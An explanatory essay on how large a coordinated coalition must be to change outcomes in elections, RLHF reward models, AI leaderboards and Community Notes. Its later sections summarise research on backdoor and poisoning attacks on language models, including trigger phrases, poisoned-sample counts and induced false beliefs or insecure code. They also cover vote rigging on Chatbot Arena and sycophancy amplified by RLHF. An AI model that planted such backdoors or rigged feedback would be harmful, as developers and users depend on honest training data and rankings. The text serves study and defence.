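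The problem gets worse in a large electorate. Suppose A leads B by 1,000 points and C by 3,000, and somebody asks voters with the ranking B, A, C to bury A by ranking it last. B wins if 1,001 to 1,999 of them do so, but C wins if more than 2,000 do. In an electorate of a million under impartial culture, about 167,000 people have this ranking, so the plan succeeds only if between 0.6 and 1.2 percent of them follow it.

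With more than three options, an insincere vote can also backfire if too few voters join in. Slinko and White describe a five-option Borda election with 41 voters, in which ten voters can replace the winner with an option they prefer if at least eight of them cast the same insincere ballot. If only two to six do so, their last choice wins.

Wilson and Reyhani, in *The Probability of Safe Manipulation*, calculate how often a safe call exists in large three-option elections under impartial anonymous culture.

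| Rule | Some coalition can manipulate | A safe call exists | Safe share of manipulable elections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 29% | 29% | 100% |
| Borda | 50% | 35% | 69% |
| Veto | 53% | 22% | 42% |

Under plurality, only voters who rank the winner last can gain by switching, and no change of winner can leave them worse off. Plurality is less vulnerable than veto if coalitions can coordinate fully, but more vulnerable if voters can only follow a public call. Under impartial culture, Wilson and Reyhani expect the chance of a safe manipulation to approach 1 for voters who rank the winner last and 0 for those who rank it second. The score gaps between options grow only as √n, while the number of potential followers grows as n, so overshooting becomes almost certain if they all respond.

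Poor coordination therefore makes manipulation rarer but doesn't eliminate it. *Is it ever safe to vote strategically?* (Slinko and White, 2013) extends the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem by proving that, with three or more options, every rule that is neither dictatorial nor imposing has a profile in which a single voter can manipulate safely. *The Complexity of Safe Manipulation under Scoring Rules* (Ianovski, Yu and colleagues) gives a fast method for finding safe votes under Borda. But a safe vote can still fail if too few people cast it, as Slinko and White say happened with Nader supporters who preferred Gore to Bush and could safely have voted for Gore.

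### When another coalition fights back

Suppose a million voters toss coins between A and B, and then 5,000 more people vote for B and 4,000 for A. The added votes cancel except for 1,000 extra votes for B, which reverse 68 percent of B's losses. Two opposed coalitions of 100,000 people each have no effect, because only the difference between their sizes counts, and it must be of order √n to matter. With about 100,000 people on each side, a difference of 1 percent is enough, so neither side can judge its chances without knowing the other's size very precisely.

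With three options, the effects of opposing coalitions may not cancel out. In the Borda election where A leads B by 1,000 points and C by 3,000, suppose 1,001 voters who prefer B to A to C bury A, and 1,001 voters who prefer A to B to C bury B in return. A and B each lose 1,001 points and C gains 2,002. C wins by three points, although all 2,002 of these voters like C least.

Groups with a common opponent can also thwart each other. If A is winning a plurality election, B's supporters may be able to elect C by switching, and C's supporters may be able to elect B. Each group would prefer that the other switch, but if both do, the switches offset each other. Wilson and Reyhani find that, under impartial anonymous culture, both groups have a safe manipulation in about 11 percent of large three-option plurality elections.

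### Gelman's voting blocs

People can also agree to vote together before they know which option they will support. *Forming Voting Blocs and Coalitions as a Prisoner's Dilemma* (Gelman, 2003) models such blocs in a legislature or committee. The members first vote among themselves, then all vote for the option that won inside the bloc. There are two options and no abstentions, the agreement is binding, and each voter independently favours each option with probability 1/2. A voter's power is the probability that changing their vote would change the final result.

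A member of a bloc of k people has power only if the rest of the bloc is evenly split and the bloc's votes decide the election. The probability of both is about

√(2/(πk)) × (2Φ(c) − 1).

The chance that a bloc of k members splits evenly, √(2/(πk)), falls as the bloc grows. The chance that the bloc decides the election, 2Φ(c) − 1, where c is k divided by the square root of the number of voters, rises with the bloc's size but levels off once c is above 2. The product of the two is each member's chance of deciding the election, and it is largest at c = 1.4. With a million voters, the best bloc size is therefore 1,400, and each member decides the election about 1.8 percent of the time, compared with 0.08 percent when there are no blocs.

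The bloc lowers outsiders' chance to 0.03 percent. The average for all million voters falls from 0.08 to about 0.03 percent, because the bloc is such a small part of the electorate. If everyone else forms blocs too, each voter's chance is about 0.064 percent, the same as in the earlier election by districts and still lower than without blocs. Gelman's example with nine voters shows the same pattern.

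| Arrangement | Power of a bloc member | Power of an outsider | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No blocs | – | 27.3% | 27.3% |
| One bloc of three | 39.1% | 15.6% | 23.4% |
| One bloc of five | 37.5% | 0% | 20.8% |
| Three blocs of three | 25.0% | – | 25.0% |

Gelman describes this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person does better by choosing selfishly whatever the others do, but everyone ends up worse off if they all do so. Here, unusually, the selfish choice is to cooperate with a small group. The blocs are also unstable. Nine voters in three blocs of three would all gain by dissolving them, and then any three would gain by forming a bloc again. Gelman conjectures, but does not prove, that no arrangement is stable if voters always pursue an immediate gain.

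Gelman and Katz (2001), in *How Much Does a Vote Count?*, prove that no system of blocs can give voters more average power than simple majority rule. Gelman notes that if each voter is equally likely to favour either option, a voter's power is 2s − 1, where s is the probability of being on the winning side. Majority rule always puts as many voters as possible on the winning side, so it gives the highest average power.

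In the model, joining a large bloc can reduce members' power when their preferences are predictable. If each member of the 1,400-person bloc favours A with probability 55 percent, the rest of the bloc almost never splits evenly, and a member's power drops to about 0.0015 percent, far below the 0.08 percent of a voter in an electorate without blocs. Gelman concludes that large blocs make sense only if their members' preferences roughly balance. With two options, a group that already agrees gains no power by binding itself, since its members would vote the same way anyway. Small blocs can tolerate more predictable preferences. A bloc of three benefits all its members if each one's probability of favouring A is between 21 and 79 percent.

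Gelman limits the coin-toss model to legislatures because voters' preferences are correlated in large electorates. The US Electoral College shows how misleading the model can be elsewhere. Most states give all their electoral votes to the state's winner, so each state acts as a bloc, and under the coin-toss model voters in large states have the most power. But when Gelman and Katz used the results of past presidential elections instead, they found that voters in small states had the advantage. Large states have close elections only slightly more often than small ones, which was not enough to offset the minimum of three electoral votes that every small state receives.

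## Does the threshold hold for reward models on contested comparisons?

Chatbot developers also collect votes, by showing people pairs of answers to the same prompt and asking which they prefer. In the most common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer uses these choices to train a reward model, a second network that scores answers, and then trains the language model to produce answers that score highly. Raters who coordinate their choices are a coalition, and they should find it easiest to change the result of a contested comparison, one on which honest raters split close to evenly.

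### From choices to scores

Developers usually turn choices into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. The idea is older. According to *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (2023), Ernst Zermelo used it in 1928 to analyse competitive chess. The model assumes that the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between their scores:

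P(A preferred to B) = σ(score of A − score of B), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

A gap of 0 means a 50 percent chance, a gap of 1 means 73 percent, and a gap of 3 means 95 percent.

To fit the scores, the developer minimises a loss, which is large when the model gives a low probability to the choices people actually made. If a raters chose A and b raters chose B, the loss for this pair is

−a × ln σ(gap) − b × ln(1 − σ(gap)).

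The slope of this loss, as the gap changes, is (a + b) × σ(gap) − a. It reaches zero when σ(gap) = a/(a + b), so the best-fitting gap makes the predicted win rate equal to the actual one. Solving for the gap gives

gap = ln(a/b),

which is the log-odds of A's win rate. A 50–50 split gives a gap of 0, a 55–45 split gives 0.20, and a 90–10 split gives 2.20. As Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, this model can express disagreement only by shrinking the gap. A gap near zero could therefore mean that nobody cares much or that raters are sharply divided.

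### One comparison with 10,000 votes

Suppose 10,000 honest raters compare A and B, and each is equally likely to prefer either. The number of honest votes on the comparison, r, replaces n, so c is now k/√r. A's lead has a standard deviation of √r, or 100 votes. When the split is nearly even, the gap is about twice the lead divided by r, so chance alone typically moves the gap about 2 × 100/10,000 = 0.02 away from zero.

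Now suppose 100 more raters all vote for B. If the honest raters split 5,000 to 5,000, the gap becomes ln(5,000/5,100), or about −0.02. The coalition's effect is as large as the sampling noise. In general, k added votes shift the gap by about 2k/r and the noise is about 2/√r, so the ratio of the shift to the noise is k/√r.

The sign of the gap shows which answer has more votes, so the probabilities for the two-option election also apply here, and 100 coordinated votes reverse 68 percent of B's losses. The threshold for changing the preferred answer in a single comparison is of order √r.

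As in an election, how even the split must be for √r votes to matter depends on the number of voters.

| Honest votes (r) | √r | True support for A that is within one standard deviation of a tie |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 25% to 75% |
| 100 | 10 | 45% to 55% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 49.5% to 50.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 49.95% to 50.05% |

In a 55–45 comparison with 10,000 votes, A's expected lead is 1,000, so a coalition of 100 is far too small to change the result. With four votes, the same comparison is nearly a coin toss, and one or two people can decide it.

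### Every vote moves the score

A coalition too small to change the winner of an election has no effect, but a reward model's score shifts with every vote. In the 10,000-vote comparison, each added vote for B lowers the gap by about 0.0002, whichever answer is ahead. Ten added votes therefore lower it by about 0.002, although they rarely change its sign.

How this affects the chatbot depends on the next stage of training. The developer trains the language model to raise the average score of its answers, with a penalty for drifting from the original model. A number β sets how much the score counts relative to the penalty. If this training reaches its optimum, the probability of each answer is proportional to its original probability multiplied by exp(β × score), according to the survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026).

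The table below is calculated assuming that training reaches this ideal result, that the original model gives only answers A and B, equally often, and that the reward model fits the votes on this pair exactly. The honest raters split 5,000 to 5,000, and the whole coalition votes for B. The trained model then gives answer A with probability a^β/(a^β + b^β).

| Coalition | Gap | Chance of A, β = 1 | Chance of A, β = 10 | Chance of A, β = 50 |
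|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | −0.002 | 49.95% | 49.5% | 47.5% |
| 100 | −0.02 | 49.5% | 45% | 27% |
| 1,000 | −0.18 | 45% | 14% | 0.01% |

A hundred votes barely matter at β = 1, but at β = 50 they turn an even choice into one that favours B by nearly three to one. I chose 50 to illustrate the effect, not to estimate what any developer uses.

At β = 1 the model gives A exactly as often as a randomly drawn rater would choose it. Social choice theorists call this a random dictatorship. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) proves that no participant can gain by misreporting to a random dictatorship. This does not contradict Gibbard's theorem, which covers only rules without chance. The paper also shows that pooled RLHF is a random dictatorship if raters always choose the answer they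 prefer and each rater's share of the votes does not vary between questions.

Stronger training (a larger β) brings the model closer to majority rule, but the threshold stays at √r because training amplifies the random noise in the honest votes as well as the coalition's shift. Averaged over the honest raters' coin tosses, 100 coordinated votes raise the chance that the model gives B from 50 percent to 50.5 percent at β = 1, about 70 percent at β = 50, and 84 percent as β grows without limit. The last figure is the same as in the two-option election.

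Some developers skip this training and instead use "best-of-N" selection, in which the language model drafts N answers and the system returns the one the reward model scores highest. If the language model drafts A and B equally often, the system returns the lower-scoring answer only when all N drafts are that answer, which happens about 0.1 percent of the time with ten drafts. Even a tiny gap in scores therefore almost always determines which answer is returned, so the square-root threshold applies in full.

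Amplification also depends on how often the original model gives B. If it does so 1 percent of the time, the same 100 votes at β = 50 raise that to only 2.7 percent. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a general version for any behaviour that an answer either shows or does not, such as agreeing with a user's false belief. The change in the behaviour's frequency is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is its original frequency, so a model that almost never or almost always behaves this way changes little. For small β, the behaviour becomes more common if answers that show it have a higher average score than answers that don't. A coalition that wants to encourage a behaviour would therefore only have to make the first average higher than the second. For large β, a few answers with extremely high scores can outweigh the difference in averages and reverse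 the direction of the change.

A different design would keep a coalition's influence proportional to its size. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) proposes training several reward models so that the share of them preferring A matches the share of raters who do. A separate language model learns from each reward model, and one of these language models can be picked at random for each request. In the example above, 100 added votes would raise B's share to about 50.5 percent. With a single reward model, strong training instead pushes towards the majority's choice, an effect that *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) calls preference collapse.

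### When the voting theorems apply directly

Most prompts have more than two possible answers. Suppose the developer fixes a list of m answers to one prompt and collects the same number of votes on every pair. If each answer can have any score, then, as in the one-pair calculation, the best fit predicts the same number of wins for each answer as it actually has. An answer's predicted wins are the sum of σ(its score − the other answer's score) over all its comparisons, and this sum rises with its score. So ranking the answers by score is the same as ranking them by wins.

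If every rater judges every pair of m answers consistently, a rater's favorite answer wins m − 1 of that rater's comparisons, the next wins m − 2, and so on. These win counts are Borda points. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved that preference learning for RLHF ranks answers by Borda count when raters differ in unrecorded ways. Their proof assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random and a separate score for each answer. Halpern, Micha and colleagues trace the underlying identity to Zermelo and note that later authors rediscovered it several times.

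Borda is an anonymous scoring rule, so the theorems about coalition size apply directly. Pritchard and Slinko's average threshold for three-option Borda is 0.846√n, or about 85 coordinated raters out of 10,000, if no answer is favoured. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that raters have the same incentive to misreport as Borda voters, for example by burying a rival.

Suppose 10,000 raters compare each pair among answers A, B and C. A beats B with 55 percent of the votes and C with 60 percent, and B beats C with 68 percent. A has 11,500 wins, B 11,300 and C 7,200, so A gets the highest score. If 101 more raters join and all rank the answers B, C, A, then B gains 202 wins, A gains none, and B moves into first place. These 101 raters, about √10,000, are enough even though A beat B by 1,000 votes in their direct comparison, because B's large win over C had put it close behind A overall.

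Each rater usually sees only some of the pairs, so a ballot is not a full ranking. That does not affect Procaccia and Rosenschein's argument about small coalitions, which requires only that contributions be independent, be limited in size and have enough variance. Some developers also replace the votes on each pair with the majority's choice before fitting. Halpern, Micha and colleagues note that this gives Copeland's method, for which the threshold also holds.

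*Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) applies the Borda result to public rankings of AI models, where a vote between two other models can also change a model's rank. Other researchers have asked whether the result holds when answers don't have separate scores, as is always the case in a real reward model.

### What a real reward model changes

A real reward model is a neural network that computes every score from the same parameters. It has to, because users ask questions that no rater has seen. A vote on one pair therefore changes the scores of other answers, including answers to other prompts.

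Suppose a very simple network scores answers only by length, and raters judge 1,000 pairs of a long and a short answer, with ten votes on each pair. If the honest raters vote at random and the network fits a single score gap between long and short answers to all 10,000 votes, 100 coordinated votes spread anywhere across the pairs will reverse the preferred length 68 percent of the time when the honest votes go against the coalition. If each pair had its own gap, the coalition would need about three votes on each, or roughly 3,000 in total, for a similar effect. Sharing the gap therefore cuts the votes needed to steer all the pairs by a factor of about 30, and the effect extends to prompts outside the data. But the coalition could no longer change one pair without changing the rest.

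With more features, a reward model can give the higher score to an answer that every rater ranked lower. Halpern, Micha and colleagues describe a theorem by Ge and others showing that this can happen when scores are a weighted sum of fixed features. The model is fitted to all the comparisons at once, and other comparisons may affect the fit more than the unanimous one. Every standard voting rule respects unanimity, so this model doesn't match any of them. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) reports that Hollender and Kraiczy found a way to reweight the Bradley–Terry loss that prevents this failure.

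In the worst case, one rater can manipulate the outcome. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) studies a method for learning from raters with diverse preferences, and constructs an example in which a single rater makes the resulting model almost arbitrarily bad. The rater does this by greatly overstating a preference about a feature that is irrelevant to everyone. The square-root theorems rule this out by assuming that one ballot can shift the totals only by a limited amount. Because the example is deliberately extreme, it does not show how often one rater could do this in practice.

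Uneven coverage causes a different problem. In the three-answer example, suppose the developer's list also includes a lightly reworded copy of C, and raters treat it exactly like C. A now has 17,500 wins and B has 18,100, so B takes first place without anyone changing a vote. Adding the copy has the same effect as 101 coordinated raters. Halpern, Micha and colleagues explain that such near-duplicates arise naturally because language models often express the same answer in many ways. They describe a version of the loss that gives less weight to answers that closely resemble many others, which fixes the problem if the developer can measure similarity between answers well.

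Coverage also matters because votes are spread thinly. If raters cast 10,000 votes on 2,000 separate pairs, each pair has five, and two or three coordinated votes can reverse the result on a contested pair. If all the votes on a pair agree, the one-pair formula gives an infinite gap between the two scores. Siththaranjan and colleagues avoid this by adding a small penalty for large scores.

The votes may not be independent. Anthropic's public HH dataset has 169,352 comparisons from 115 people, or about 1,470 each, according to *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025). On an issue that runs through the whole dataset, such as whether longer answers are better, one side would typically lead by about 410 votes if the votes were independent coin tosses. If each rater instead picked a side at random and always voted for it, the lead would typically be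 about 11 raters (√115), who together cast nearly 16,000 votes. The real figure probably lies between these. So √n depends on whether n counts votes or people, and a coalition of a dozen raters could be large by either measure.

AI raters might strengthen the dependence. In *TaP* (2025), a study of automatically generated preference data, human raters agreed with each other nearly 80 percent of the time and AI raters more than 90 percent. The higher agreement may reflect shared habits, or AI raters may be more consistent at spotting the better answer.

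### How common are contested comparisons?

Raters often disagree about which of two answers is better. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) measured this in two datasets in *Diverging Preferences*. In MultiPref, which has about 10,000 pairs with four raters each, raters preferred opposite answers on 39 percent of the pairs, leaving out cases where the only preferences were slight. In HelpSteer2, which has 12,000 pairs with three to five raters each, the figure was 24 percent.

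Most of these disagreements came from taste or vague prompts. Length was a factor in 38 percent of the disagreements in MultiPref and 44 percent in HelpSteer2, but people seem unlikely to organise a coalition over length. A group might well care about the 16 percent of disagreements in MultiPref that involved safety, or the 5 percent in which one answer complied with a request and the other refused it.

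More recent measurements are similar. Jha (2026) found in *Whose Gold?* that two experts who judged the same MultiPref pair gave different labels 50.1 percent of the time. Experts and crowdworkers disagreed just as often when the two answers came from models of very different quality as when the models were closely matched. In *AttuneBench* (2026), which tests emotional intelligence, pairs of raters agreed on the better response between 49 and 63 percent of the time. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), people agreed 56 percent of the time on which of two arguments was more persuasive.

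Some of this comes from individual raters being inconsistent. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), raters judged 75 comparisons a second time and preferred the same answer in 68 percent of them, or 59 percent of those where their original preference had been slight. This inconsistency helps a coalition because its members vote the same way every time, while honest raters' votes partly cancel out.

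A low agreement rate doesn't show how many comparisons are close enough to a tie for √r votes to matter. An 80 percent agreement rate could mean that 89 percent of raters favour the same answer on every pair, or that raters are unanimous on 60 percent of the pairs and split evenly on the rest. To tell these apart, we need many votes on the same pair, which few datasets have. Zhang, Milli and colleagues list one rater per prompt for HH and another dataset, PRISM. Their own dataset, Community Alignment, has 2,582 prompts with at least ten raters. Even with ten raters, a pair on which opinion is evenly divided will produce a split of 7–3 or wider about a third of the time.

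The number of contested comparisons also depends on which answers the developer shows people. Zhang, Milli and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and found that preferences varied widely within each country. But the English answers of 21 language models were so alike that they matched only 41 percent of people's preferences. If raters choose between near-identical answers, the data won't contain the comparisons on which their values conflict. Community Alignment included more varied answers for this reason.

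People may also split evenly because both answers are fine. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) found that for 79 percent of 107 prompts, at least two thirds of the raters accepted more than one response. Reversing a comparison between two acceptable answers would do little harm.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues found that their Bradley–Terry reward models separated the two answers about as strongly when raters disagreed as when they agreed, whereas the one-pair calculation implies small gaps on contested comparisons. They tested the models on 500 comparisons from each dataset that they had kept out of training. Even on MultiPref pairs that most raters had called a tie, a model trained on majority labels gave the higher-scoring answer an average win probability of 66 percent. Training on every individual vote lowered this to 58 percent, which is still a reward gap of about 0.3, or 16 times the sampling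 noise in the 10,000-vote example.

The training data included no votes on those pairs, so the gaps came entirely from what the network had learned from other pairs. Some of what it learned may have little to do with quality. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that when the training data mixed pairs with opposite preferences, reward models tended to rely on superficial cues such as text format. So 100 votes on one question could decide the answer to a similar contested question that nobody rated, or have no effect, and the square-root formula can't predict which. To find out, researchers have to alter the training data and measure what changes.

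## How much corrupted feedback has changed models and rankings in experiments?

Most of the published experiments don't vary the size of the dataset, so they can't show how the number of altered comparisons needed to change a model depends on it. If 250 are enough for a model trained on 100,000 comparisons, a model trained on 10 million would take 250 if the number is constant, 2,500 if it grows as the square root of the dataset size, and 25,000 if it is a fixed share.

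### A constant number: 250 documents

The best evidence for a constant number of poisoned documents comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a study by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. The team trained 72 language models from scratch on between 6 billion and 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They mixed in 100, 250 or 500 documents in which gibberish followed a particular phrase, to test whether the trained model would write gibberish whenever that phrase appeared. Researchers call this hidden behaviour a backdoor, and the phrase its trigger.

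The backdoor failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 in models of every size, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up only 0.00016 percent of its training tokens. If 250 documents were just enough for the smallest model, the largest would need nearly 1,200 if the required number grew with the square root of the amount of training text, and more than 5,000 if it grew in proportion to that amount.

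Larger models may learn from fewer examples, which could hide some growth in the number of corrupted examples required. Souly and colleagues therefore also kept the model fixed, giving OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo extra training on 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. Each time, between 50 and 90 corrupted examples were enough to make the backdoor work more than 80 percent of the time. In the formula they fitted to these results, going from 1,000 to 100,000 training examples raises the number required by only about five. They caution that other formulas could fit equally well over this range.

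The training settings mattered much more. With 1,000 examples, a sixteenfold increase in the learning rate, which controls how far each example moves the model, cut the number required from 90 to 20.

### Why this doesn't contradict the square root

In the coin-toss election, every honest ballot is a vote on the question the coalition cares about, but in these experiments the clean documents don't contain the trigger, so they provide no evidence about what should follow it. The coalition is in effect the only voter on that question. It has no lead to overcome, and the random variation in the lead that produced √n is absent. The coalition only needs to supply enough examples for the model to learn the pattern.

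A coalition should therefore compare its size with r, the number of honest votes on the same question, not with the size of the whole dataset. In the backdoor experiments, r is zero no matter how large n is.

Opposing examples can weaken the effect of corrupted ones. Souly and colleagues trained two copies of GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch into German after a trigger, using 90 corrupted examples out of 10,000 for one and 180 for the other. They then trained both on German questions with English answers, and about 100 of these cut the backdoor's success rate to below 30 percent. The opposing examples came last, however, and might have had less effect if mixed in with the rest.

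### Upvotes from a single user

Some developers also train on the upvotes and downvotes that users give a chatbot's answers. Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, simulated a user who can write prompts and rate the answers but can't write the answers. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on a mix of this user's feedback and ordinary feedback.

When 200 of 2,000 items were malicious, the model's rate of choosing a false statement about a made-up animal over a true one rose from 5 percent to as much as 65 percent. In another test, the model chose false financial news 34 percent of the time before the attack and 73 percent of the time after training on 100 malicious items and 10,000 ordinary ones.

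It is a coincidence that 100 is the square root of 10,000. Hillel and colleagues varied both numbers and found that success depended mainly on the number of malicious items. They suggest that ordinary feedback, which is about other things, does little to cancel a consistent push in one direction. This is the same explanation as for the backdoors.

The attack was much weaker when the model had to answer in its own words. Even 2,000 malicious items out of 5,000 did not get it to repeat the false claims, and with 5,000 out of 10,000 it did so only 16 percent of the time. What the model had learned before made it less likely to repeat them, and a count of honest votes leaves out that effect. It was easier to get the model to write insecure code. With the original 200 items out of 2,000, it did so in 60 percent of its answers to coding questions, perhaps because it already knew how to write the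 program both safely and unsafely.

### Users who organise

Groups of users can also coordinate openly, for example when music fans reorder their playlists so that a streaming service recommends a particular song. *Crowding Out The Noise* (2025) credits Moritz Hardt and colleagues with formalising this in 2023 as algorithmic collective action, in which users coordinate their behaviour to steer a machine learning model towards a shared goal. It also notes the classic problem that each member is tempted to leave the work to the others.

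*Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (2025) studies groups whose members alter their own data in a recognisable way, so that a classifier learns to link the alteration with a label the group has chosen. Suppose the classifier learns from a million users' texts, and 500 members insert an unusual phrase into theirs and label them "positive". If 30 other people use the phrase in texts labelled "negative", then 94 percent of the texts with the phrase are positive, and the classifier should learn to treat the phrase as a positive sign. The group is half the size of √n, which is 1,000 here, but it only has to outnumber the 30 people who use the phrase in negative texts.

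A second group can remove this advantage. If another 500 people insert the same phrase and attach the label "negative", the positive texts are in a slight minority and the first group achieves nothing. In experiments on classifying text and recommending items, *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives* (2025) found that a group's success rate could fall from near 100 percent when it acted alone to nearly 25 percent when another group was active. In *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives*, Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues (2026) derive limits on success that a group can calculate with only partial knowledge of the other groups' sizes and strategies.

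### Leaderboards, where honest votes do oppose the coalition

On Chatbot Arena, now called LMArena, people ask a question, see answers from two unnamed AI models and vote for the better one. The site ranks the models by fitting Bradley–Terry scores to the votes, as developers do when training reward models. All the votes count toward the same ranking, so the coalition has a margin to overcome.

In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) looked for the smallest set of votes whose deletion would change which model ranks first. They did not have an attacker in mind. Like the margin of victory, their measure lets us choose the votes after seeing all of them. The table compares their results with the square root of the number of votes.

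| Ranking | Votes (n) | Votes deleted (k) | √n | c = k/√n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, human judges | 57,477 | 2 | 240 | 0.01 |
| Chatbot Arena, AI judge | 49,938 | 9 | 223 | 0.04 |
| NBA basketball games | 109,892 | 17 | 331 | 0.05 |
| Vision Arena | 29,845 | 28 | 173 | 0.16 |
| Webdev Arena | 10,501 | 18 | 102 | 0.18 |
| Search Arena | 24,469 | 61 | 156 | 0.39 |
| MT-bench, AI judge | 2,400 | 40 | 49 | 0.8 |
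| MT-bench, human judges | 3,355 | 92 | 58 | 1.6 |

Removing two votes from Chatbot Arena moved one version of GPT-4 from second place to first, ahead of another version of GPT-4. Both votes were losses, to models ranked 43rd and 45th. In a Bradley–Terry fit, a loss to a much weaker model lowers a model's score by up to twice as much as a loss to an equal.

The table can't show how the number of deletions grows with n, because each ranking covers different competitors. The largest number was for MT-bench, one of the smallest datasets. MT-bench compares only six models, on 80 questions written to separate strong models from weak ones, so the gaps between models are probably wider.

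*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) used 1.7 million real votes to simulate an attacker who adds new votes and so can't pick the most influential ones from votes already cast. The attacker could recognise a chosen model's answers 95 percent of the time and voted for or against that model whenever it seemed to appear. The study covered five models at the top of the leaderboard and five near the bottom.

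Moving a model up or down one place took between 126 and 3,125 votes. That is 1.2 to 11 times the square root of the number of votes the model already had, and typically about three times. The second-placed model, which had 20,071 votes, needed 696 more to take first place. But the attacker had to submit 45,000 prompts to cast them, because that model rarely came up.

These results don't settle the scaling question either. The five models near the bottom had on average about a tenth as many votes as the five at the top. Moving them by up to four places took an average of 314 votes, about a fifth of the 1,517 needed for the top models. That ratio would be about a tenth if the votes needed were a fixed share of a model's total, and about a third if they grew with its square root. The gaps between the models also differed, so neither rule fits cleanly.

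Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, also started with about 1.7 million votes on 129 models and added 20,000 of their own, a little over 1 percent. When they manipulated only the roughly 310 new votes on matches involving the model they wanted to promote, it rose four places on average. When they manipulated all 20,000, it rose about ten, because votes between two other models also affect its rank. Adding up to 100,000 honest votes as well reduced the gain by about one place at most. Those votes increased the data by only about 6 percent, too little to test how many manipulated votes an attacker needs as the dataset grows.

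Fleisig and colleagues found that in a dataset of about 100,000 votes on 55 models, fewer than 2,000 manipulated votes were enough to move many models up two or three places. With up to 10,000 manipulated votes, some models rose 20 places. When they repeated the experiment with datasets of different sizes, the number of manipulated votes required grew roughly in proportion to the total. If that holds for LMArena's main leaderboard, which has more than 5 million votes, moving a model up two or three places would take around 100,000 manipulated votes. If the number required grew with the square root of the total instead, it would take about 14,000.

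This is what the theory predicts for options that aren't tied, because a true gap grows in proportion to n and chance variation only in proportion to √n. With 100,000 votes spread over 55 models, each model takes part in about 3,600. A model whose win rate is one percentage point higher than a rival's should then have 36 more wins, while chance typically moves the difference by about 42. With 100 times as many votes, the expected lead is 3,600 wins and the typical chance variation is 420. Fleisig and colleagues also found that models just below a cluster of close rivals were the easiest to move.

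Some methods of raising a model's rank need no dishonest votes. Adding ten copies of an unrelated model that usually lost to the target model but beat its rivals lifted the target from 19th place to 4th. Asking questions only in a language they handled well raised some models by 15 places, and combining the two methods raised one by 45.

### Ten ratings on a Community Note

Community Notes, the fact-checking system on the social network X, divides its ratings among many separate decisions. Volunteers write notes on misleading posts, and other volunteers rate the notes. X shows a note only if people who usually disagree both rate it as helpful. The algorithm infers each rater's viewpoint from their past ratings, so a coalition can make its accounts appear to hold different viewpoints and fake agreement between opponents.

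*Gaming Consensus* (2026) tested this on historical data from the live system and found that fewer than ten ratings could push up to 10.7 percent of lower-quality notes over the threshold. Such small numbers are expected when each decision has few voters. If 25 people had rated a note, the square root of the number of voters would be five. The accounts also need a rating history that puts them in the right places, so the attack takes more than the ratings on a single note.

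In simulations, *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025) found that coordinated raters could completely suppress helpful notes with a particular political leaning while hardly affecting other helpful notes. Raters who attacked helpful notes regardless of leaning could suppress nearly all of them. The simulations represent each rater's and each note's leaning as a single number, which is also an assumption of the real algorithm.

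### Altering a fixed share of the comparisons

Most experiments on preference training alter a chosen percentage of one dataset. *PoisonBench* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) altered 3 percent of Anthropic's HH dataset, or around 5,000 comparisons, which is about 12 times the square root of the total. The altered comparisons had a trigger phrase in the prompt and a preferred answer that mentioned a chosen subject, such as a company or a politician.

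Fu and colleagues trained 22 language models on this data. When the trigger appeared, the average increase in how often a model mentioned the chosen subject ranged from less than 1 percentage point to 82 points. Larger models were not consistently more resistant. Without the trigger, most models behaved almost exactly like models trained on clean data.

They also varied the share of altered comparisons from 0.01 to 5 percent, or from about 17 to about 8,500. The logarithm of the mention frequency rose roughly linearly with the share. But the dataset stayed the same size, so the number and share of altered comparisons rose together, and the experiment can't separate their effects. The backdoor results suggest that the number mattered more, since the clean comparisons didn't contain the trigger.

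Corrupting a reward model's safety judgments is closer to the election case, because honest comparisons on the same subject remain in the data. *SAFER* (2025) reversed the labels on safety comparisons that made up 0.5 to 5 percent of a preference dataset. The reward model became much worse at judging safety, but at some of these levels it judged ordinary chat about as well as before.

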